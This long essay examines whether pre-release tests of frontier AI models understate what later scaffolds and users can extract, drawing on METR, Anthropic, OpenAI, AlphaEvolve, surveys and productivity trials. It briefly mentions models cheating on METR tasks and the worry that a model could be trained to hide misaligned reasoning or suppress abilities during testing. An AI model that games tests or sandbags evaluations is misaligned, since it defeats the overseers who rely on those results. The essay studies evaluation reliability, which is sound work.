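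Anthropic also had Claude compare the results of different models, which revealed faults in grading and in the format of submissions. Anthropic argued that these hardly mattered because it ran each test 30 times and usually reported the best score. Reporting the best score protects against faults that spoil a few attempts at random, but not against a fault that affects every attempt, as the context limit would have.

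Readers also need to know which version of a model the testers used. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that some benchmark results for Mythos Preview came from an early internal version whose hacking abilities were very close to GPT-5.5's. The version partners received in April was much stronger. People who saw only the early results could reasonably conclude that reports of its abilities were exaggerated.

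Google and OpenAI appear to have disclosed less than Anthropic. Thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5* says that Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro gave a brief overview and often left out the results of the tests it mentioned, though Anthropic's 150-page card sometimes did the same. In *GPT 5.5*, he writes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 contained useful information but revealed relatively little about what was going on. These are one commentator's impressions, and a company that publishes little may still have tested thoroughly. But if it doesn't disclose its scaffolds, budgets and model versions, outsiders have no good reason to treat a low score as close to the model's limit.

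### What METR had to take on trust

For its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR asked OpenAI a list of questions. OpenAI's answers included that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's core results. METR assumed these answers were true and did not verify them.

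OpenAI also told METR that the measured abilities were consistent with the trend it expected from increases in effective training compute. This makes a large failure specific to this model less likely, because such a failure should have put the score below the trend. It is much weaker evidence against a failure that also affected older models. For example, when METR removed seven faulty tasks, the time horizons of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max both rose by about 28%, so comparing the two models would not have revealed the problem. The absolute level matters here because METR compared its projection with a fixed limit of 20 hours.

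The whole evaluation took about two weeks. METR received an early version of the model on November 4, 2025, and another on November 7. OpenAI answered METR's most critical questions on November 10 and confirmed the next day that the second version was final. On November 12, it warned METR that a bug might have affected that version and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. METR produced the main results in the published report after the warning, so it had very little time to experiment with new scaffolds.

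METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the arrangement as robust formal oversight.

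METR published enough detail to show how much its choices mattered. Removing the seven faulty tasks and counting cheating runs as successes would have given a time horizon of about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours. This is an extreme case, since METR had good reason not to count cheating as success, but the top of the interval is uncomfortably close to 20 hours, even without allowing for newer models.

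### Giving testers an advantage

Testers have a few weeks with a model, while later users have as long as it remains in use. For a test result to set an upper bound on what those users could achieve, the testers need an advantage that makes up for their shorter time. They might get a larger budget per task, a version of the model that does not refuse, access to its private reasoning, permission to fine-tune it, or the developer's best internal tools. The contractors in Redwood Research's example had this kind of advantage over lone terrorists.

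METR had some advantages of this kind over ordinary customers. It used its largest token budget to date and could read the model's reasoning in some of the tests. But it had no such advantage over OpenAI's own staff, who can also change the model's training. Even if OpenAI shared every tool it had, METR would at best start with the same advantages as those staff. METR relies instead on its experience that agents do worse in real work than on its tests.

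Some of the obstacles are practical. Infrastructure problems, for example, prevented METR from testing alternative scaffolds on exactly the same tasks. METR also had very few tasks that would take a person more than 20 hours. It tried two of them, making three attempts at each with an early version of the model and two with a later one. All ten attempts failed, though one got partway to a solution. A developer could give testers more time, but that would delay the release or mean testing an earlier, possibly weaker version. Sharing its best internal methods with testers would also reveal valuable commercial secrets to outsiders.

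### Known omissions and later inventions

System cards are most useful for revealing omissions that someone has noticed. After Anthropic's 2024 admission, a reader could ask whether a later test had used best-of-N. A company can also measure the effect of an omission by repeating an old test with a better set-up, as Anthropic did when it retested Opus 4.6 with the larger context. The number of disclosed gaps is a poor measure of how careful a company is, because a company that looks hard for its own mistakes will find more to disclose.

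A release report cannot list techniques that nobody has invented. OpenAI's assurance about elicitation could cover only the methods it knew when it answered METR in November 2025, and only those that improved performance drastically. OpenAI would not have had to mention several methods that each helped modestly. METR's margin left a factor of only about one and a half for everything except newer models. Three improvements that each lengthened the time horizon by 15% would together exceed that factor (1.15³ ≈ 1.52).

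## What research teams later did with the models

Research teams later use some techniques that a release report could not have listed. The clearest evidence of an elicitation gap would be a skilled team getting much better results from a released model than its developer got in testing. Nicholas Carlini's scaffold, which solved CORE-Bench with Claude Opus 4.5 soon after the model's release, comes fairly close, but CORE-Bench is still a test, in which models reproduce published papers. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve produced improvements that people went on to use, and so did an automated research loop by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI.

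### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to improve computer programs. The user supplies a starting program and an automatic way to score new versions. The models propose changes, the system runs and scores the results, and the best versions go into a database that supplies material for later prompts. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the faster Gemini Flash produces a wide range of ideas, and the more capable Gemini Pro produces better ones.

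*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), which builds on an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, points out that this kind of search happens entirely at inference time, with no training on the target problem. The existing weights could therefore already produce anything AlphaEvolve finds, given the right scaffold and enough compute.

By May 2025 Google had used it in several parts of its own AI work.

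| Use | Result |
|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres | Recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources on average |
| A matrix-multiplication kernel in Gemini | 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% |
| FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for language models | Up to 32.5% faster |
| An arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming AI chip | Fewer bits for the same function |

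These savings are worth a lot of money to a company of Google's size, but they speed up research much less than the kernel figures suggest. If making a kernel 23% faster shortens training by only 1%, the kernel must have taken about 4% or 5% of the training time. Under the formula Kwa used, 1% more computing power would speed up research by less than half a percent.

The saving in engineers' time may matter more. Google DeepMind says that AlphaEvolve cut kernel optimization from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. A year later, *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core part of the company's infrastructure. In two days, AlphaEvolve had found better rules for what a computer should keep in fast memory, a job that had taken people months. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. That gain is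 far larger than the 1% for Gemini, perhaps because Klarna's training code left more room for improvement. Google reported all these results, and it sells access to AlphaEvolve.

It is hard to calculate an elicitation gap from AlphaEvolve's results. The two announcements cover about two years, in which Google released several generations of Gemini, and neither gives version numbers for the models used. The data-centre rule had been in use for over a year by May 2025, so it must date from the spring of 2024 or earlier. Beyond that, the announcements don't show how long after a model's release each result came. There is also no obvious way to compare a model's test score at release with a saving of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. AlphaEvolve is good evidence that a well-built system can get valuable research results from existing weights, but it does not show by how much any particular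 test fell short.

AlphaEvolve also needs a lot of human work, which is easy to miss when comparing days with months. For *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a safety team used it to design probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. One large run generated and tested about 2,500 designs. The team typically built an environment, tried a small run, and worked out why the designs did worse on new data than on the data AlphaEvolve was optimizing for. They then started a larger run and fixed computing bottlenecks as they appeared.

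Google DeepMind says that it could set up most of its AlphaEvolve experiments on more than 50 open mathematical problems within hours. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in 20%. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent significant effort over many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would guide AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. Both accounts can be right, because writing a first version of a problem may take an afternoon, but an expert often has to notice from the early results that the score rewards the wrong thing, and then fix it. A release test that supplies a finished scoring rule leaves out this work.

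### Karpathy's research loop

In March 2026 Karpathy let an AI coding agent experiment for two days with training a small language model. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that shortened training. When Karpathy applied these changes to a larger but still fairly small model, training took 11% less time. *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), a post on the personal blog gu-log, reports that the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

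Only about one experiment in 35 produced a useful change, but the agent could measure each result and discard the failures. This kind of simple loop nearly tied for first place in the comparison by Zou and colleagues. The agent needed a good way to score results and hundreds of routine experiments, but no elaborate search. The improvements also carried over to a larger model, which is a better sign than a higher score on the model the agent had been tuning.

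But this ability had already shown up in release tests. Claude Opus 4.6, released the month before Karpathy's run, reached a 34-fold speed-up on Anthropic's own test of this kind. Karpathy's 11% gain was much smaller because he had already tuned his code carefully, whereas an expert could make Anthropic's starting program four times as fast within a day. Whichever model Karpathy's agent used, someone who had read Anthropic's test results would have expected an agent to be good at this work and would probably have overestimated the gain on well-tuned code.

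Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, soon ran a variant of the loop on Liquid, a template engine he had created in 2005. Willison (2026) reports that it found dozens of small optimizations that made Liquid 53% faster at reading and rendering templates. Developers had missed these improvements in two decades of work on Liquid, though it is unclear how hard anyone had looked for them.

Both men knew their programs extremely well and could choose a sensible score. Their results therefore show what an expert with an agent can do, which is also the combination that matters inside an AI company.

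### Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures

Individual successes are a biased sample, because people seldom report that an agent ran for two days and produced nothing. Figures for a whole company avoid some of this bias. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that only direct evidence from inside the companies can.

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first results of an index that measures how much of its research and development Claude does. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the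 work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. At any one time, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the internal platform that Anthropic's staff use most.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), published by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude grader then assigned the level of AI involvement.

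So Claude judged Claude's contribution, using records that people had written for other purposes. Nearly two-thirds of the work was just below the line between AL3 and AL4, so slightly generous grading there could change the result a lot. The line may also make the rise look steeper than the change in ability. If many kinds of task were close to AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have raised a quarter of them to AL4 within six months. The index is reasonable evidence that Anthropic's staff now delegate much larger pieces of work, but it doesn't mean that Claude produces 26% of Anthropic's research progress.

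OpenAI made a related claim on September 6 in *Research acceleration* (2026). The company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organization were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the time researchers worked.

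The eWeek article *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure of 3.1 measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that runs all night and produces nothing useful adds as much to the total as one that finds a better training method.

The spending figures are more useful for judging release tests. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. By comparison, AISI's cyber runs cost about $10 each on average, and Epoch AI allowed $300 for each attempt at an Erdős conjecture. The 90th-percentile researcher's daily spending would cover about two dozen attempts at that limit. The comparison is loose because researchers divide their daily spending among many tasks.

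OpenAI also has modest evidence that agents removed a bottleneck. Researchers used to bring problems with their experiments to office hours held by other teams. Attendance fell for several teams during 2026, and one stopped holding the sessions. Posts to one of the main internal support channels also fell, and OpenAI knew of no other human support channel that had taken over the questions. These declines are harder to inflate than a count of agents or tokens, because researchers presumably stopped asking colleagues once they could get answers more easily elsewhere.

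### Models and ways of working changed together

None of these series isolates the elicitation gap, because the companies introduced new models at the same time as they changed their tools and habits. Let *Q*(*M*, *W*) be the amount of research a company gets done with model *M* and way of working *W*. Between February and August, a company goes from *M*₁ and *W*₁ to *M*₂ and *W*₂. The change in output has two parts:

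*Q*(*M*₂, *W*₂) − *Q*(*M*₁, *W*₁) = [*Q*(*M*₁, *W*₂) − *Q*(*M*₁, *W*₁)] + [*Q*(*M*₂, *W*₂) − *Q*(*M*₁, *W*₂)].

The first bracket is the gain from using the old model better, and the second is the gain from replacing it. Only the first is part of the elicitation gap. To separate them, a company would need to know *Q*(*M*₁, *W*₂), which is what the February model could do with August's tools and habits. Anthropic's index rose from under 1% to 26%, but the published series doesn't show how much of the rise came from each. If the February model could have led 3% of the work under August's conditions, nearly all the rise came from new models, but if it could have led 20%, most of the rise came from people learning to use the old model better.

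Testing the new tools with the old model and the new model with the old tools can give two different estimates of how much each contributed. Some tools are useless until a model is good enough to run them, as Goemans and colleagues suggest for complex scaffolds. In that case, a company relying on the first test would attribute nearly all the gain to the new model, while a company relying on the second would attribute much of the same gain to the tools.

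The number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly since 2025. Researchers with more chips would run more experiments even if their agents had not improved. The mix of tasks also changed, because researchers gave agents longer and harder jobs as their confidence grew.

METR dealt with one of these confounds when it examined Anthropic. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the company's acceleration, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that METR thought other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. But AI assistance here includes both better models and better use of them, so even an exact figure would not measure the elicitation gap.

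The estimate of the acceleration also depends on the method. METR's main figure was 1.9 times the earlier pace, but Lorica reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the comparison period, from 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration.

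Anthropic's estimates were lower than METR's. Its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi, and the card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not released. thezvi concedes that, with released models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. So part of the evidence for acceleration depends on including the unreleased models. That evidence concerns the speed of the whole research programme, and we can learn very little from it about how much more people got out of each model after testing it.

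### What the agents still needed from people

OpenAI's data also contain some of the best evidence that agents remain limited in real research. From January to July 2026, agents succeeded more often on the tasks researchers gave them, at most task lengths. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

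These success rates probably overstate the agents' abilities somewhat. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome it could not establish. Choosing a promising research question usually has no clear result, unlike work such as fixing a broken program, so the data provide the least evidence about the work that seems hardest for agents.

The futurist Ramez Naam makes a sceptical argument from the same data. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports his view that AI could still automate only short chunks of the research process. He also saw no sign by September that AI progress was speeding up. METR's November report, based on unreleased models, seriously challenges the second point but does not refute the first. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI still helped mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that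 fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures, 9% against a threshold of at least 15%, imply a much smaller shortfall. Neither estimate shows how much more a released model could speed up research. A company could double its pace of research with help from AI and still be far from a process that keeps accelerating by itself.

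The interventions are also compatible with a large speed-up, depending on how long they take. If a researcher spends ten minutes correcting an agent on a task that would take a person eight hours, that is only about 2% of the original time. If the correction takes two hours, it is 25%, and the speed-up on that task can't exceed a factor of four. OpenAI reported how often people intervened but not how long they spent, which is needed to calculate this limit.

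Agents do worse when results can't be scored automatically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, from July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. These agents included the one that reached its deadline with most of its tokens unused. Two papers are a small sample, and researchers may be strict when judging other answers to their own questions. Still, the failure fits the pattern in AlphaEvolve and Karpathy's loop, which succeeded where a program could measure whether a result was better. Kirgis and colleagues' agents could also build and run experiments, but they had no score to guide them towards a paper worth accepting.

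The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to overcome this limit. Noahpinion summarizes his argument that AI research resembles the mathematics at which AI suddenly became very good, because much of it consists of working with great persistence through many easy opportunities. Karpathy's 700 experiments are a good example. The argument is convincing for the parts of research that resemble tuning a training program, but less so for deciding which results matter. According to both companies, people mostly make those decisions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who broadly agreed with METR, said in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that AI was speeding up the company's research but it was hard to say exactly how much. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI could not yet make the most important contributions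 to model training on its own.

### Testing the same weights again

To measure the effect of later improvements directly, testers would keep the weights fixed and evaluate the model at release, after three months and after six, using the best methods available each time. Goemans and colleagues propose a similar approach without a fixed timetable, in which developers watch public leaderboards and code repositories and reassess models already in use when new techniques appear.

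A good version of the experiment would need a few precautions:

1. At release, the testers save the exact weights, the scaffold and the budget. The safety filters around the model also have to stay the same, since a new filter could lower the score.
2. They prepare a separate set of tasks for each date, matched for difficulty. If they reused the old tasks, engineers could tune their scaffolds to them.
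3. At each date, they run the original set-up on the new tasks. Any change in its score means that the tasks or the service have changed, not that anyone has learned to use the model better.
4. They then run the best current set-up, once with the original budget and once with whatever a serious user would now spend. This separates better tools from more compute.
5. They test the newest model in both the old and the new set-ups, which supplies the missing terms in the equation above.

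They would also have to record the hours people spent on prompts, scoring rules and corrections. Otherwise, if a team worked harder each time, the model would seem to need less help.

The task sets would have to be large. METR's improved scaffold raised GPT-4's success rate from 30% to 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant with 195 tasks. By the usual formula, testers would need about 550 tasks in each of two separate sets to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size. Few testers have that many research tasks, and long ones are especially scarce. Running both set-ups on the same tasks at each date would reduce the number needed.

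METR's experiment on GPT-4 already follows part of this design, since METR published the results about nine months after that version of the model came out. Anthropic's rerun of its tests on Claude Opus 4.6 with a larger context and Epoch AI's extra attempts at the Erdős conjectures with GPT-6 Astra also follow part of it. All three test the same model under better conditions, but none tests it on a series of fixed dates, so they can't show how quickly the gap opens.

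Public monitoring would miss some of the most important scaffolds, because their builders keep them private. Goemans and colleagues mention a complex scaffold that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code in the autumn of 2025 to misuse the model. Outsiders can't see an AI company's internal research tools either. The company could run the retests itself, but its best engineers will usually prefer to work with the newest model.

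Interruptions to a company's use of its models could provide some of the missing evidence with less effort. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work involving Astra to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. OpenAI published these figures to show where the computing power went. If a company had to withdraw its newest model as a research assistant while its staff kept their current tools, the change in the amount of work they completed would help separate the model's contribution from that of the tools. The staff would have to use the older model long enough for the disruption of switching to pass.

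Three and six months may also be the wrong intervals for a company's own research. The Indian Express lists three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. By the time of a six-month test, the company's researchers would have switched to a newer model several times. The relevant measure for them is how much they can improve a model's performance in the few weeks before the next one arrives. Six months or longer is more appropriate for models that outsiders continue to use, especially those with public or stolen weights.

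## Staff surveys and productivity trials

Until somebody runs retests like these, the most direct way to find out how much a model helps researchers is to ask them or time them at work. Published results range from a slowdown of about a fifth to a thirteenfold time saving. They vary partly because the studies cover different models and partly because "how much faster" can mean several things.

### What Anthropic's staff reported

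Anthropic surveyed small groups of its technical staff about Claude Opus 4.5 and then about Opus 4.6. It asked how much more productive each model made them and whether the model could do an entry-level researcher's job.

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 18, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code | 16, including infrastructure and maintenance staff |
| Median productivity | 2 times | 2 times |
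| Mean productivity | 3.2 times | 2.5 times |

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic would rule out the danger if fewer than half of respondents thought the model could fully automate a junior researcher and the median productivity estimate was below 3x. Both conditions held. None of the 18 respondents thought the model had reached the threshold, though two called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with caveats.

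The mean was above 3. If the estimates were accurate, the mean would be the better guide to the company's total output, because a few people who get ten times as much done add a lot to it. But the highest estimates are the most likely to be exaggerated, and they hardly affect the median. With computing power held fixed, the formula Kwa used gives a research speedup of about 1.5 times if researchers are twice as productive, and about 1.9 times if they are 3.2 times as productive.

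The mean then fell for Opus 4.6, the stronger model, probably because Anthropic asked different people. The Opus 4.5 group were mostly enthusiasts, who each spent over two hours testing the model on their own work. Anthropic wanted a broader group for Opus 4.6 because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, though it admitted that people who have used a model less also find it harder to judge. The broader group is more informative about realized speed-up across the company, but heavy users are a better guide to potential speed-up, since their colleagues may later learn to work the same way.

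Most of the Opus 4.5 respondents would rather have lost the model than Claude Code, the scaffold they used it in. Anthropic concluded that the scaffold contributed more to their productivity than the model did. In the notation of the last section, the respondents preferred *Q*(*M*₁, *W*₂), the old model with the new tools, to *Q*(*M*₂, *W*₁), the new model with the old tools. This is suggestive, but it doesn't measure either contribution, because respondents could have replaced Opus 4.5 with a model that was nearly as good, while losing Claude Code might have meant going back to a much clumsier way of working.

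In the Opus 4.6 survey, Anthropic asked 16 staff almost directly about the elicitation gap. The question was whether the model was more than 50% likely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher if it had three months of improvements to its scaffold and tools. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Some of the last five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It recorded the final result as 0 of 16.

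Several respondents also said that the model had enough "raw power" for entry-level research, and that with some help it sometimes finished a week's worth of such work in less than a day. But it did not have enough context, tools and scaffolding, and they expected that fixing this would take significant effort. These comments are compatible with answering "unlikely" to a question about three months, but they suggest that some respondents might have answered differently about a year.

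### METR's objections to the survey

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the survey was poor evidence for ruling out a dangerous ability. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the survey would have given the same unanimous result whether all 16 respondents put the chance at 40% or at zero. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting respondents write in any percentage.

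The wording may have influenced the answers too. At the start of the survey, Anthropic told staff that it was one of the company's main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached the threshold. The most important question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". The question also specified "modest" improvements to scaffolding, so somebody who expected a large engineering effort to succeed could honestly have answered "unlikely". Anthropic left out the word "modest" when it first reported the result.

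METR considered the follow-up conversations a smaller problem. Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied higher risk, and they might have felt pressure to change their minds. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no reason to suspect strong pressure. Still, the procedure could only lower the count, because Anthropic did not ask the other eleven whether they had been too pessimistic about the model. One of the five people it contacted never directly answered the question after the follow-up. Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no, which METR criticized in its original review. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question, but METR said it would be more accurate to report fifteen answers below 50% and one missing.

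METR's most important criticism for the elicitation gap is that staff may not be able to estimate AI's effect on their own work accurately. METR especially doubted that they can estimate the upper limit of what better elicitation would get from a model they have barely used. To answer well, a respondent would have to predict scaffolds as effective as the one behind the 427-fold kernel result before anybody had built them.

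METR's objection about acceleration without full automation also applies to the survey question. METR gives the example of AI that does all the engineering, runs all the experiments and analyses the results while people still choose the direction of research. Everyone in the survey could correctly say that such a system had not replaced a researcher.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on its own evaluations and on the model having been public for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report. A company deciding whether to release a model does not yet have months of public use to draw on. Public use is also weaker evidence about AI research than about other fields, since outsiders might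 not hear that a company's own research had sped up.

### Speed, value and a wider survey

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers inside and outside the organisation, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It tried to separate changes in speed from changes in value, which people easily confuse. The change in speed is how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and the change in value is how much more useful the work is to the person, their team or their managers. The daily literature reviews in Cunningham's example are a large gain in speed but a much smaller gain in value.

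The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed. The median gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. With one wording, respondents reported gains in value of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. Better models, better tools and more practice could all have contributed to the rise, so it can't show how much more value people got from any single model.

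METR warned that even the figures for value may be too high. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. Seven respondents estimated gains of at least 10 times on two or more of the value questions. METR could examine public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group. METR leaned weakly towards thinking these estimates were more realistic, because its staff knew its earlier research on overestimation, but the staff may have overcorrected or had different work to do.

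The distinction also makes Anthropic's figures harder to interpret. METR suspects that Anthropic's respondents considered the tasks they now do with AI and estimated how long those tasks would have taken by hand. This overstates the gain, because some of those tasks would not have been worth doing by hand. METR recommends asking about value instead, and surveying managers or productivity researchers, who may judge more objectively than the people doing the work. Larger samples would also help, and METR notes that Anthropic later polled about 130 people on Slack for its Claude Mythos system card. However, more answers to a badly defined question would still be hard to interpret.

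### What the transcripts show

A METR researcher tried to estimate the gains without relying on workers' impressions. The study used 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven METR staff in January 2026, and worked roughly as follows:

1. A language model summarized each transcript, keeping the code changes.
2. A second model judged which parts of the work had succeeded, and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce them without AI.
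3. The researcher estimated the time people had actually spent by counting the ten-minute periods in which they had typed at least one message.
4. Dividing the time without AI by the time with it gave a saving for each person and day.

The average time savings for the seven people ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. The researcher calls these figures a soft upper bound on how much more productive the staff really were. The judging model's time estimates were mostly longer than people's estimates for the same tasks, and were usually off by a factor of two or three. The savings also included work that had little value. In a small sample from one person, tasks that the person would not have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time.

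People also do some of their work without Claude Code. The researcher gives the example of someone who spends four hours coding with Claude Code, which makes them four times as fast, and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the same output would have taken 20 hours, so the overall speedup is 2.5 times. But this assumes that the person would otherwise have done 16 hours of coding. If they used to divide their time equally between coding and meetings, and needed both in fixed proportions, the formula for partial automation gives a speedup of only 1.6 times.

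The person with the largest saving ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the other six each averaged between about 1 and 1.5. Seven people are too few to show that running more agents caused the saving, and the additional tasks may have been less valuable. Still, running several agents at once may let a skilled user get much more from the same model than a colleague does. A trial that gives people one task at a time would miss any such benefit.

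### Timed trials

METR's first trial is the best-known evidence that people overestimate how much AI helps them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 developers worked on 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, in large open-source projects they knew well. After a developer defined a task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on it. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the developers still believed it had cut their time by about 20%.

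Participants in the trial thought they had worked 1.25 times as fast with AI as without it, but they had actually worked 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the median of 2 in Anthropic's surveys by the same factor gives about 1.3. This correction is very rough because the trial used early 2025 tools and people may since have become better or worse at judging their gains.

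Other trials found that AI helped. For *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers a complex programming task and estimated that AI cut the time they spent on it by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. Engineers who spent more hours a day on code gained more. The difference from METR's result may come from the task, the tools or the people. METR's developers knew things about their own projects that the AI didn't, and such knowledge matters less when researchers choose one task for everybody.

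METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

METR regards these figures as unreliable and probably too low. By then, many developers were unwilling to do half of their tasks without AI, even for $50 an hour (the first trial had paid $150), so the trial lost some of the developers who expected AI to help them most. Between 30% and 50% of the participants also held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble recording how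 long each task took.

Randomized trials are usually better evidence than surveys because they don't depend on memory or impressions. However, the trials become less reliable as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people will agree to work without it. The first trial remains strong evidence about experienced developers in early 2025, but the second is only weak evidence about how much had changed since then.

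### A company that wanted to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows developers at a mid-sized software company for much longer than a trial does. It uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, the packages of code changes that developers submit for colleagues to approve, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity, measured in merged pull requests, within twelve months. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code.

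By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2. Some of this increase might have happened without AI. To estimate AI's contribution, He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they started using the tools, relative to colleagues in the same month whose use had not changed. Their main estimate was that AI use at the April 2026 level multiplied output by 1.46.

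The gain was only about 12% when a developer first adopted the tools, and most of the total gain came with further use. In a separate analysis by time since adoption, output was 1.51 times its previous level after three months, 1.55 times after six and 1.99 times after nine. A trial of people in their first weeks with the tools would have missed most of the eventual gain.

This looks like what one would expect if people need months to learn to use a model well, but the models also changed. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both came out during the study, and He and colleagues could not separate their effects from those of experience. When they tested for the effect of an imaginary model release in August 2025, they found one as large as for the real releases. More productive developers may also use AI more. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Two stricter methods gave gains of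 only about 1.14 and 1.18 times, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, though He and colleagues think these methods attribute too much of the rise in early 2026 to the calendar and too little to AI.

A target also gives people a reason to inflate the count. He and colleagues found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers were not splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. But none of this shows that the added code was valuable. Pull requests that fixed bugs rose even faster than those that added features, and the records did not show whether the bugs were old or came from new AI-written code.

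Reviewing all this code became a problem because each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though defects can take longer to appear. The company may therefore have reduced *r*, the share of the old working time that goes into review, partly by automating more of the review and partly by letting people check less carefully.

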